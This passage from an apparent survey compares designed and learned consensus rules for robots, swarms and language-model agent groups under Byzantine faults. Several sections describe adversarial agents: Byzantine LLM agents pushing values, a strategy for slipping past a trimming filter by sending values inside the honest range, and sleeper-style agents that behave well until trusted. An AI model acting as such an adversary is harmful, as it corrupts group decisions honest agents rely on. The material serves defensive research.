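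The method is then equivalent to ordinary distributed Q-learning on the network formed by these pairs, and Kar and colleagues' earlier theorem applies unchanged, so all tables converge to the optimal values with probability 1. Checking the network condition takes time that grows with the cube of the number of agents, whereas no efficient method is known for checking robustness in general. But the condition requires many links. In the researchers' design for ten agents and F = 1, seven agents are linked to every other agent, which uses 42 of the 45 possible links.

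The method was tested on ten simulated robots with six tasks to complete in order. For each task, the group had to choose the pair of robots that would lead to the lowest total cost. In each round, the attacker replaced the messages on one random link with values of 10,000. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks, while a trimming method chose the wrong pair for four.

This test was especially hard for trimming because, as the researchers define the costs, each choice of pair gives a nonzero cost to only one of the ten robots. That robot's value tends to be the highest honest one, so the others discard the only first-hand information about the cost. No true value could be above 500, so the filter would easily have removed the false ones. The trimming method's mistakes therefore probably came mostly from the honest values it removed.

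Reaching the exact optimum does not contradict Hairi and colleagues, because the attacker here controls links, not agents. If the attacker alters an honest agent's message on the way, comparing it with copies that took other routes reveals the change. But the copies all match when the agent itself sends false values, so this filter would not catch the attacker in the first simulation, which sent the same parameters to everyone.

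### The same idea for actor-critic learning

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) extended the method to actor-critic learning. Agents now pass on their neighbours' full sets of parameters, and each agent accepts the most frequent version of a set if at least r − F copies match. Every pair of agents must have either at least r routes of one or two links between them or at most r − 2F − 1 such routes, where the designer chooses r > 2F. If r takes its smallest value, 2F + 1, then F + 1 matching copies are enough. The condition on routes is less demanding than the earlier one because the attacker is weaker and can corrupt only F transmissions per step across both rounds. For ten agents and F = 1, the paper's design now needs 24 links.

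With linear critics, the parameters converge with probability 1 to the same limits as without an attack. Like those in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' original algorithm, the policies are guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, so protected agents can still learn the worse joint action, as in the two-action game. Unlike the 2021 theorem, this one does not require the attacker's behaviour to settle.

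In the experiment, ten simulated agents had to form a circle around a landmark. The attacker added positive offsets to the parameters in messages on one or two of the first agent's links. Over 10,000 episodes and five runs, agents using the new method earned as much reward as agents using ordinary averaging without an attack. Agents earned less with ordinary averaging under attack, parameter-by-parameter trimming or the 2021 method. The agents again used neural networks, so the convergence theorem does not apply, but the proof that the filter accepts only true messages still applies. The filter compares copies without interpreting the parameters, so the proof holds for a network of any size.

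The new method requires more communication than ordinary averaging, which takes 48 messages per round on the network with 24 links. It adds 306 relayed copies, each containing all of an agent's shared parameters. Digital signatures might reduce this communication where agents can use them. If each agent signed its parameters together with the round number, a receiver could detect any altered message without asking for copies. The attacker could still block messages, and losing messages in only one direction could again unbalance the weights, so the agents would need a way to handle those losses.

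### After training

These methods protect the messages that agents exchange while they learn. Figura, Lin and colleagues note that attacks can also happen once the policies are in use, but do not address that case. By then, agents have normally stopped exchanging parameters, so the filters have nothing to check. A hacked robot can still stop in the middle of the corridor, and a robot whose policy relies on other robots' reports can still receive false ones.

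Accurate critics may even help an attacker that changes its behaviour after training. In the 2021 theorem, the honest agents learn to do well given how the Byzantine agents act during training. If a robot always gives way during training, the others learn that they can safely go first. If it then stops giving way, they may crash, even though every message during training was true and every critic was correct.

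Agents that keep averaging during operation also need protection at that stage. If one of several buildings sharing an electricity limit always sent a price of zero, it would hold down its neighbours' prices, and the group could exceed the limit. A trimming filter or learned trust between agents might reduce this effect. But a building with unusually high demand may honestly report an unusually high price, which the trimming filter would also discard.

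## Simulations comparing learned rules with designed consensus rules

Even when a designed rule is proven to work, a trained policy might do the same job faster or more reliably, so researchers compare the two in the same simulator from the same starting positions. The result depends partly on what each rule can observe and how success is defined, so a learned policy can do better for reasons that have little to do with learning.

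### Meeting quickly or meeting exactly

In 1,000 runs of the 20-robot rendezvous test, Hüttenrauch and colleagues found the trained policies faster than the averaging formula but less exact. The reward probably explains much of this, because it strongly encourages the robots to gather quickly but gives them little incentive to close the last small gaps. The penalty at each step is the average distance between robots divided by 100, plus 0.001 times the size of the team's actions. Robots scattered at random over the 100-by-100 arena start about 52 units apart on average, which gives a distance penalty of about 0.52 per step. Once the average distance is down to 0.1, that penalty is only 0.001 per step, the same as for an action of size 1.

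The formula was also at a disadvantage because these robots could not immediately move in the direction it gave. The extra controller accelerated the robot towards the formula's speed and direction at the same time, so a robot facing away from the group sped up in the wrong direction until it had turned around. The researchers tuned the controller's three settings by hand, whereas a typical policy trained for four to six hours on ten processor cores. An automatic search for the best values of those settings would have made the comparison of speeds fairer.

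The policies also had more information than the formula uses. All of them observed the nearest wall, which is not in the formula and could serve the robots as a landmark. The best policy also observed its neighbours' headings and relative velocities, and it left about half as much distance between the robots as policies without the headings and velocities.

A policy trained with 20 robots also worked with 100, and again closed the distance fastest. The network can handle the larger group because it processes each neighbour's distance and direction separately, then chooses an action from the average of the results, whose size does not depend on the number of robots. If the first stage computed each neighbour's relative position, the average would point in the same direction as the rendezvous formula. The network could therefore learn a rule close to the designed one, but training does not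 require it to.

In these tests every robot saw all the others. When robots could see only 40 units away, a policy trained with 20 robots did worse with 10, because they were less likely to see each other. The formula has a similar weakness, since its guarantee holds only if the network is connected.

### Imitating a planner that sees everyone

*Learning of Coordination Policies for Robotic Swarms* trains its rendezvous policy to imitate a central planner, without using rewards. The planner finds the smallest circle that contains all the robots and sends them to its centre. For robots at 0, 3 and 12 on a line, the centre is 6 and the average is 5. The robot at 12 travels 6 units to the centre instead of 7 to the average, so the group can meet sooner at the centre.

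The designed rule in this comparison, the circumcentre law, has each robot apply the planner's method to itself and the robots it can see. If each of the three robots sees only those next to it, they start out towards 1.5, 6 and 7.5. Robots following this law provably converge if they can move directly where the law sends them. Robots using the learned policy could also send messages of 25 numbers, which might tell the robots at the ends about those they could not see. The learned policy did poorly without messages. Robots using the designed rule sent none, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of learning from that of communication.

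With messages, groups using the policy met sooner on average than groups using the circumcentre law at every size tested, but the averages left out runs in which the group never met. The policy's success rate could fall sharply in large groups, which it had not seen in training. Suppose one rule gathers the group in all 25 runs, taking 100 steps on average, while another takes 80 steps on average in 15 runs and fails in the other ten. The second rule has the lower average time, although most users would prefer the first. The paper reports success rates but gives no score that combines them with speed.

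The researchers also worked out roughly what the messages meant. Policies that sent two numbers per message did about as well as those that sent more, while policies that sent only one did much worse. The two numbers seemed to act as a vector that influenced which way the receiver moved, and a single number cannot represent every direction on a plane.

The same training method produced policies for a coordination task in which each robot had to cover a different target. The policies performed nearly as well as the central planner in small groups but failed more often in larger ones. The researchers knew of no designed rule for this task that used only local information, so they could not compare the policies with one.

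### Steering away from a partner to meet it

For the swimmers among vortices, Li and colleagues found that policies trained in still or slow water behaved much like the designed rule of turning towards the group's centre, and performed only about as well as that rule even in fast vortices. The designed rule already worked in still and slow water, so training there did not push the policies to improve on it.

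The 59% improvement in faster vortices is relative, so if the designed rule succeeded in half of all runs, for example, the learned policy would succeed in about 80%. The policy sensed the current, which the designed rule ignored, but most of its advantage came from responding better to its partner's position. When the researchers replaced the policy's readings of the current with zeros, its success rate fell by only 4%.

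The formula that Li and colleagues fitted to this policy shows how the response differs. The table gives the formula's output in four situations, all with the partner 36 degrees to one side. One vortex spacing is the distance between the centres of neighbouring vortices.

| Partner's position | Designed rule | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 spacings away, to the left | Full left | 75% left |
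| 0.1 spacings away, to the right | Full right | Full right |
| 1 spacing away, to the left | Full left | 66% left |
| 1 spacing away, to the right | Full right | 16% left |

In the last case, the swimmer turns slightly away from its partner, which helps it escape its vortex. This is easy to see in the table but not in the formula, which has 32 coefficients. A user would also have to know the vortex spacing, because distances in the formula are relative to it.

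The policies also beat the designed rule in groups of three and four. The task gets harder as groups grow, because every pair must end up close together and four swimmers form six pairs. Policies trained with three swimmers also beat the designed rule in groups of two and four. The researchers tested these group sizes only in still water and in vortices twice as fast as the swimmers.

A better designed rule might have narrowed the gap. The paper shows that the current separates nearby swimmers fastest at the edges of vortices, and it recommends choosing meeting places elsewhere. A planner that sent swimmers away from those edges to meet would have been a stronger baseline than a rule that ignores the current.

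### Agreeing on the more common colour

The robots and swimmers could meet anywhere, but Kaiser, Potten and Hamann (2023), in *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception*, studied a decision with a right answer. Twenty simulated robots drive over a two-metre-square floor of black and white tiles and must agree on which colour covers more of it. Half start with the opinion that it is black, and half that it is white.

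Each robot repeatedly drives around for about ten seconds, measuring how often the floor matches its current opinion. It then broadcasts that opinion to robots within 70 centimetres, for longer if the match was better. Finally, it uses the opinions of up to four neighbours to choose its next opinion. The designed rules for this last step are the voter model and the local majority rule. The longer broadcasts favour the correct colour under both rules. Without them, the voter model would pick the correct colour only half the time if the robots started evenly split.

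The learned rule is a small neural network with four inputs: the share of neighbours that say white, the number of messages, the current colour under the robot and the robot's previous opinion. The researchers trained it by artificial evolution rather than the reinforcement learning described earlier. They started with 50 random networks. In each of 600 generations, they favoured the networks whose robots ended with the correct opinion and made copies with random changes. They repeated the whole process ten times to get ten networks.

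*Learning from Evolution* (Kaiser, 2024) tested such networks on mostly black and mostly white floors and added a new hand-written rule to the comparison. Each cell below shows how often the robots agreed on the correct colour within 400 seconds, and their average time to agreement in the runs where they agreed. The networks had trained only on floors with an 80:20 colour split, and their figures are medians across the ten networks.

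| Rule | 80:20 floor | 66:34 floor | 60:40 floor | 55:45 floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 100%, 95 s | 97%, 155 s | 83%, 193 s | 60%, 206 s |
| Local majority | 97%, 70 s | 84%, 85 s | 73%, 87 s | 61%, 94 s |
| Evolved, mostly black floor | 100%, 56 s | 100%, 85 s | 98%, 112 s | 86%, 140 s |
| Evolved, mostly white floor | 100%, 55 s | 99%, 87 s | 87%, 115 s | 59%, 130 s |
| New rule, mostly black floor | 100%, 51 s | 99%, 72 s | 93%, 89 s | 77%, 108 s |
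| New rule, mostly white floor | 100%, 51 s | 99%, 73 s | 93%, 91 s | 75%, 109 s |

The 2023 paper reported results only for mostly black floors, because control experiments had suggested that the colour made no difference. On those floors, the evolved networks were at least as accurate as both designed rules in every test. But on the hardest mostly white floors, the median network was slightly less accurate than either rule. Networks have to learn the neutrality between colours that the voter and majority rules have by design, and many had picked up a preference for one colour. This did little harm on the easy training floors but mattered when the evidence was weak. Only four of the ten networks were more accurate than both designed rules on the hardest floors of both kinds.

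The time limit also affects the ranking. On the hardest floors, the voter model and the majority rule were each right in about 60% of runs. The voter model ended without agreement in 27% of runs and with the wrong colour in about 13%, while the majority rule always led to agreement and was wrong in 39%. Among runs that reached a decision, the voter model was right about 82% of the time, so a user who could wait longer would probably prefer it.

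The network again has more information than the designed rules, because it uses the colour under a robot when the robot makes its choice, while the voter and majority rules use only the neighbours' opinions. Kaiser and colleagues expected this extra input to help. Other designed rules also use more of a robot's own measurements. *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) describes one in which a robot adopts a neighbour's opinion if the neighbour's measurements support that opinion more strongly than the robot's measurements support its own. It also describes rules that combine observations and messages using Bayes' theorem. These rules would have been harder to beat, although some need more communication.

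The 2023 paper also tested a reward that did not depend on the correct colour. It favoured robots that could predict their own sensor readings, in the hope that agreement would make the readings more predictable. All ten evolved networks led to agreement, in a median time of 41 seconds, faster than any rule in the table. Some networks always led the robots to choose black and the others white, whatever the floor looked like. They satisfied agreement and termination, but the robots chose correctly half the time.

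### Turning a network into a written rule

To write the new rule in the table, Kaiser first measured how strongly each input affected the networks' decisions. In seven of the ten networks, the neighbours' opinions mattered most. The floor colour under the robot often had a large effect too. Kaiser left out the number of messages because it was nearly always at its maximum of four, and the robot's previous opinion because it gave much the same information as the floor colour.

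The first written version was a weighted sum. With w for the share of neighbours that say white, and g equal to 1 on a white tile and 0 on a black one, the robot chooses white if

0.75w + 0.25g ≥ 0.5.

This rule is slightly biased towards white. If two of three neighbours report white, the sum is at least 0.5, so the robot chooses white whatever the floor colour. If two of three report black, it chooses black only when it is also on a black tile. Kaiser found the bias by reading the formula and confirmed it in the simulations, whereas the networks' biases only became visible through testing.

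The second version, shown in the table, treats the colours alike:

- If at least three quarters of the neighbours agree, the robot adopts their opinion.
- Otherwise it chooses the colour under it.
- If it has received no messages, it keeps its opinion.

This rule was more accurate than the majority rule on every type of floor. It was also more accurate than the voter model on all but the easiest floors, where both were always right. It was faster than the voter model on every type and faster than the majority rule on the two easier types. Averaged over the two colours, it was right 76% of the time on the hardest floors, compared with 73% for the evolved networks, and it was faster than they were. Part of its lead over the older rules comes from the extra floor reading, but it has the same information as the networks. Learning was useful here mainly for discovering a good rule that people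 could then write down and correct.

Kaiser notes that the analysis did not recover the networks' full strategy. The written rule is new, though inspired by the networks, so results for one may not apply to the other. The rule also covers only two options, so a choice among three colours would need a new version.

Researchers can also describe a policy with a map instead of a rule. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce the Agent Response Map in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*. It shows where a trained policy makes agents gather and which regions it makes them avoid. They used it on robots that assemble into shapes and on a predator–prey task. Such a map can reveal a one-sided response like the swimmers' without fitting a polynomial to it, but it does not provide a rule that can run in place of the network.

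### Learning whom to trust

None of the tests so far included faulty agents. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) added them to a version of the voter model. The main experiments had 16 agents on a four-by-four grid, each linked to the agents directly beside, above and below it. The correct value was always 1. Each reliable agent had a probability between 0.7 and 1 of starting with the correct value, and the unreliable agents always sent 0.

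In each of 30 rounds, a reliable agent took a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusted. It could then start or stop trusting one neighbour. The agents learned these choices by Q-learning over 20,000 episodes, with a reward of +1 if an agent and all its neighbours held the value 1, and −1 otherwise. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times with the unreliable agents in different places.

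One set of simulations compared learned trust with two fixed alternatives, in which agents either trusted everyone or had an "oracle" tell them which neighbours were reliable. A larger share of reliable agents had the correct value with learned trust than when agents trusted everyone. This advantage also held when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random. In a test where three quarters of the agents were reliable, performance stayed similar on grids of up to 100 agents.

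However, the agents were not good at identifying unreliable neighbours. They often distrusted reliable ones, and pairs of reliable agents rarely trusted each other. The reward may be one reason, because under the paper's definition an agent next to an unreliable neighbour that always holds 0 can never earn +1. It gets −1 whatever it does, so it cannot learn from the reward which neighbour to ignore.

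The success measure also gives agents little reason to trust anyone. Suppose each reliable agent starts with 1 with probability 0.7. If the agents ignore all messages, an average of 70% hold the correct value throughout. If an oracle lets them copy only reliable neighbours, the expected share is still 70%, because each copied value has the same 70% chance of being correct. Ignoring everyone would therefore have matched the oracle on this measure, which makes trusting everyone a weak baseline.

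Measuring full agreement would distinguish agents that ignore each other from agents that copy one another. Twelve reliable agents all hold the correct value only 1.4% of the time if they ignore each other, but about 70% of the time if they copy only one another, remain connected and have enough time.

The test did not include a trimming filter or a local majority rule. Trimming might have worked well against agents that always send 0, but it would have had no guarantee on this grid, because tolerating even one Byzantine agent requires every agent to receive values from at least three others, and the corner agents receive them from only two. An even simpler rule, in which each agent adopts the largest value it receives, would do better, because a single correct reliable agent can spread the value 1 to every reliable agent connected to it. This rule exploits the fact that 1 is always correct,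 and training can do the same. Changing the correct value between episodes would prevent this.

### Trust that responds to behaviour

In Fung and colleagues' design, an agent's policy takes only the agent's current list of trusted neighbours as input. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it normally makes the same sequence of trust decisions in every episode, whatever messages arrive. If a reliable neighbour breaks down later, the agent cannot detect it. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) addresses changing behaviour more directly by comparing three types of reinforcement learning under five kinds of attack on a network of connected devices. In one, the sleeper attack, an agent behaves well until others trust it.

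Other researchers borrow ideas from reinforcement learning but write the trust rule themselves. In *Resilient Consensus via Weight Learning and Its Application in Fault-Tolerant Clock Synchronization* (2020), an agent gives each neighbour a reward at every step. The reward is close to 0 if the neighbour's value is far from the agent's own. The rewards determine a credibility score that starts at 1, and the agent weights its neighbours in proportion to their scores. Three neighbours with scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 would get about 48%, 48% and 5% of the weight given to neighbours. Unlike Fung and colleagues' agents, these agents respond to what their neighbours send. But an honest agent with unusual information also loses credibility, much as a trimming filter would discard its value.

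In *Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Agent Resilient Control*, Hou, Wang and colleagues started with deep multi-agent reinforcement learning and moved to an explicit adaptive law for consensus with faulty agents. Like Kaiser, they used learning to arrive at an explicit rule.

Hand-written trust rules are also easier to analyse than learned ones. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) studies malicious agents that attack only some of the time. Each agent adds up trust values for each neighbour over time, and averages only with neighbours whose totals are close enough to the highest. The paper proves that the legitimate agents reach consensus with probability 1, and bounds how far the attacks can move them from the value they would otherwise have reached. The limits on Byzantine agreement do not directly apply, because the trust values give agents evidence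 beyond the messages. The guarantee depends on how reliable that evidence is.

*Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) presents a rule that judges neighbours by their past behaviour and by how well their values fit locally, using a measure that outliers cannot easily distort. Unlike a trimming filter, the rule works without assuming a maximum number of faulty agents. It would be a harder baseline for learned trust to beat than agents that trust everyone.

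### A network that reverses the ranking

These simulations mostly draw starting positions, floors or faults at random and report averages. They are good evidence about conditions drawn in the same way, but a different rule can be best on a network that rarely or never appears in the tests.

In the network with two groups of ten, each robot has nine neighbours in its own group and one in the other. Under Kaiser's new rule, if the robots stay in place and one group starts with white and the other with black, the groups disagree forever, even if nearly every floor tile is white. A robot in the black group hears from four neighbours, at most one of which reports white. At least three quarters of them report black, so the robot keeps choosing black and never uses its own floor reading.

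The local majority rule gets stuck in the same way. Under the voter model, the slowest rule in Kaiser's tests, a robot sometimes copies its one neighbour in the other group, so all the robots eventually agree with probability 1. In the simulated arena, the robots keep moving and meeting new neighbours, which makes a lasting division unlikely. A designer using the new rule for fixed sensors would have to test it on their network or prove that it cannot get stuck there.

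## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a learned policy that observes text and acts by writing text. Developers train language models to predict text and then, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems, but rarely to agree with other agents. Experiments can therefore show whether a policy that is good at many other tasks also finds a consensus rule when a group needs one, and whether adding rules from consensus theory outside the policy helps the group agree.

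### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Every agent in a group ran the same small open model, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, with about 8 or 14 billion parameters. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent everyone a proposal with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid agreement only if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

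In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, fewer than half of the groups succeeded.

| Runs | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning about possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |

Most failures were termination failures, in which the group ran out of rounds. Every agent was honest in the last two rows, which differ only in the agents' instructions. Agents that read the warning also took about twice as long to agree.

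Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one made the success rate collapse, again mainly because groups ran out of time. The stopping rule probably contributed, because Byzantine agents also had a vote. If three or four Byzantine agents all vote to continue, the group stops only when all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round.

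### A written rule that takes one round

When there are no faults and every agent receives every other agent's messages, a simple written rule that all agents adopt the first agent's number solves this task in one round. Suppose agents 1 to 4 start with 12, 40, 7 and 31. After one exchange of messages they all choose 12, which is valid because agent 1 started with it, and they can stop immediately. The rule works equally well for 16 agents. Adopting the smallest number also works, and does not require the agents to have identity numbers.

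No theoretical limit explains the failures, because messages arrived on time, no agent crashed, and the agents had names. The agents lacked a common rule. Suppose agent 1 holds 12 and the smallest number among the four agents is 7. If agents 1 and 2 always adopt agent 1's current number while agents 3 and 4 always adopt the smallest, then after one round they hold 12, 12, 7 and 7 and never change again. Either rule would have produced agreement if all four had used it.

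The agents had instructions to look at what most others were proposing. But four random starting numbers are all different nearly nine times in ten, so at first there is usually no majority to join. The agents could use their justifications to suggest a rule, but then they would have to agree on whose suggestion to follow.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because whoever writes the rule has already done the coordinating. Putting the rule in the instructions would have tested whether the models could follow it, which is probably much easier than inventing one together.

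The written rule would have worked fairly well even with the Byzantine agents in this experiment. Because those agents had to send everyone the same message, the honest agents would always agree on the first agent's number, or on the next agent's if the first stayed silent. If one agent in nine is Byzantine and equally likely to be any of them, the result is valid at least 8/9 of the time. No rule can guarantee validity here, because if all nine agents propose different numbers, any number the group chooses might be the Byzantine agent's.

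### How strongly models follow the majority

More capable models agree more often, and older experiments suggest why. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two labels with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and chose again. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first label was close to

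P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where m is the share of agents that currently choose the first label minus the share that choose the second. The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large β it always joins the majority.

This formula explains why large groups have more trouble agreeing. Even when everyone agrees, an agent switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is about 1.8% for β = 2. On average, that would leave 0.18 agents disagreeing with the rest in a group of ten, and about 18 in a group of 1,000. To keep the average below one in a group of N agents, β has to be greater than about (ln N)/2, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive. For most models, β also fell in larger groups. They estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

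*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could message only their neighbours in a network. Groups of 4 to 16 agents had to agree on either 0 or 1. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed in at least 99% of runs, while the weakest agreed in 67%. But the task had no starting values and no validity condition, so agents that all chose 0 by default would have succeeded without sending a message.

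Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 85% of runs in small networks but almost never with 100 agents. Some groups failed because they settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. The scoring also makes success less likely in large groups, because a run fails if even one agent gives a different answer. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of ending with the right value, all of them would do so in 61% of runs with 16 agents but only 5% of runs with 100.

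### A frontier model with conflicting preferences

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested a recent frontier model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, on a harder problem. Thirty-six agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue, and could see only their neighbours' colours. If they all agreed, half earned £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half earned the reverse. Otherwise nobody earned anything. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, compared with 165 of 2,160 for agents using six older open models.

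| Network | Agreement without messages | With messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few hubs with many links | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Small world | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Nine groups of four, with few links between groups | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

The theory of majority rules helps explain the last row. ChatGPT 5.6-sol was much more likely than the open models to give up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours chose the other one. That helps in well-mixed networks. But once every group of four has settled on a colour, most of each agent's neighbours share its colour, so no agent switches, just as in the earlier network with two groups of ten. Messages let the agents get around this by telling their neighbours about colours further away. A theorem about a written rule can therefore help predict where a learned policy will fail, if the policy behaves much like the rule.

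Agents can still lack a common rule in these games, even though a rule such as "everyone choose blue" would end every game in one round and earn each agent at least £0.15.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects on Mistral Large, one of the open models. Its agents agreed in 28 of 30 games when they could send messages only to the whole network, but in 13 when Jones and colleagues also let them write to individual neighbours.

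### Agreeing on plans and codes

Some models coordinate well without discussion. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tests agents that must settle who goes to which goal, and compares their choices with a written rule that favours the lowest-numbered agent. With five of the seven models tested, the agents' first choices matched in over 90% of conflicts. The rule settles every conflict, but with all seven models, agents finished the task 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average than agents following the rule. Presumably the models' choices suited the situation better, which made up for occasional disagreements. An engineer could combine the two by letting the models decide and using the rule whenever they disagree.

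Agents have more trouble when they hold different information and must first invent a way to share it. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which agents defuse simulated bombs, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the problems when one agent had all the information and tools, but only 41% when these were split among three agents. Communication failures accounted for 30% to about 75% of lost games, depending on the model, and stronger teams more often established a working communication code.

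Developers can also train models to agree. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a method that has agents debate a question and then trains the model to prefer responses that support the group's consensus. The model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, an approach closely related to reinforcement learning. After one round of training, all three agents in a debate agreed on 43.4% of questions, up from 13.4%.

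Part of this gain came from clearer formatting, which cut the share of responses that the researchers' program could not read from 11% to 0.6%. But if unreadable responses occurred independently, fixing them would have raised full agreement only to about 19%, so most of the gain probably came from the agents' answers becoming more alike. Greater agreement is useful only if the answers are also right, and agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors.

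### Trimming what the agents see

Engineers can apply a rule to the messages before the agents read them, rather than rely on the agents to find one. Anand and Pappas (2026) did this with the trimming filter in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Their 15 honest agents ran Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model than either Qwen model, and again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. This version was easier because any common number counted as success, even if no agent had started with it, and because each run lasted a fixed number of rounds, so the agents did not have to decide when to stop.

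When every agent heard every other, unfiltered groups often failed even when they satisfied the 3f + 1 bound, which allows up to seven Byzantine agents alongside 15 honest ones. When the researchers set the filter to the true number of Byzantine agents and showed the model only the remaining values, agreement rose to nearly 100% over 30 runs per setting. Extra rounds did not help unfiltered groups with six Byzantine agents, which failed in all ten runs whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

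In another test, the filter always removed six values from each end, regardless of how many agents were Byzantine. Each percentage below comes from ten runs.

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row has no false values to remove, so the filter must help in some other way. With 15 values, removing six from each end leaves the middle three. Suppose the agents' numbers range from 3 to 48 and the middle three are 22, 24 and 27. Every agent sees roughly the same three numbers, and if they all choose something in that range, the spread falls from 45 to at most 5 in one round. In effect, the filter gives the agents a common rule they lacked, which is to move to the middle. If every agent receives the same three numbers, a program that picks the middle one reaches exact agreement immediately,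 without a language model.

A short list may also be easier for a small model to handle. Researchers could test this by showing each agent three values chosen at random, which would make the list just as short without steering the agents toward the same values.

Ten runs are too few to measure the effect in the first row precisely. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and if the filter made no difference, a gap as large as the one between six and ten successes would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Across the three rows, the filtered groups succeeded in 30 of 30 runs and the unfiltered ones in 11 of 30, so the filter clearly helped.

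The trimming theorem does not guarantee this result, because it covers agents that average the values left after trimming, and a language model can reply with any number. A program could force each reply into the range of the remaining values. Byzantine agents then could not pull an honest agent outside the honest range, but the honest agents might still settle on different numbers within it.

### An adversary that knows about the filter

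The Byzantine agents in these experiments were easy to filter out. They were instructed to push towards the top or bottom of the range, and their instructions did not mention the filter, so they sent exactly the values that it removes. This also explains why the filter kept working with more than seven Byzantine agents, even though the 3f + 1 bound means that some attack can succeed beyond that point.

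Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could send values within the honest range. Suppose nine honest agents hold 24 and six hold 26, and three Byzantine agents also send 26. Each number now has nine supporters. The filter removes three values from each end, leaving six of each, so the honest agents can't see that most of them hold 24. Agents that average the remaining values would all move to 25 and agree. Language-model agents looking for a majority to join might split, and the adversary could keep supporting whichever number had fewer supporters. Nobody has tested the filter against such an attack in this setting.

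The filter made little difference on a network with some links missing. The researchers checked every possible division of this network and found that it met Vaidya and colleagues' condition for up to four Byzantine agents. With four or fewer, agents agreed in most runs even without the filter. Anand and Pappas suggest that the network's many links gave the honest agents enough protection. But unfiltered agents did badly in fully linked groups, which have even more links. The shorter lists of messages that agents received on this network might explain the result better, and would also fit the filter's success without adversaries.

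### Filtering written answers

Numbers are easy to sort, but most of what language models produce is not. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) adapt trimming to written answers with a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent goes through the same steps in every round:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives, and its own, from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct.
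3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the rest.

The network must be (F + 1)-robust, where F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any agent may have. Trimming numbers requires (2F + 1)-robustness because it can discard F values from each end, while this method discards only the lowest-scored answers. The weaker condition ensures that at least one agent's information can still reach everyone after filtering. It does not guarantee that the agents agree or that their answers are right, because that depends on how well they score answers.

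The researchers compared this with an earlier method in which agents report how confident they are in their answers. The table shows the accuracy of the honest agents using the stronger model on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after six rounds of communication on the same type of network. Where the two methods' starting accuracies differed slightly, the table gives both.

| Problems and model | Before | Self-reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
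|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 69% and 68% | 55% | 71% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% and 78% | 18% | 68% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The earlier method does badly because the Byzantine agents claim complete confidence, the attack it is least able to resist. Having each agent ignore the others is a harder baseline to beat, and in the last two rows the stronger agents would have done better without communicating. The newer method seems most useful when honest agents can learn from each other. On MATH-500, the two agents that used a weaker model improved from 43% to 60%.

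Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent can keep a wrong answer by giving correct ones low scores. Using the filter with seven agents for six rounds also takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

### Choosing an answer without a leader

Groups of agents can also use a fixed formula to make the final choice. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) divide the agents into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score every answer on five criteria. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast protocol that gives every honest evaluator the same list. Each honest evaluator then combines the scores with the same formula and picks the answer with the highest result, so they all agree without negotiating.

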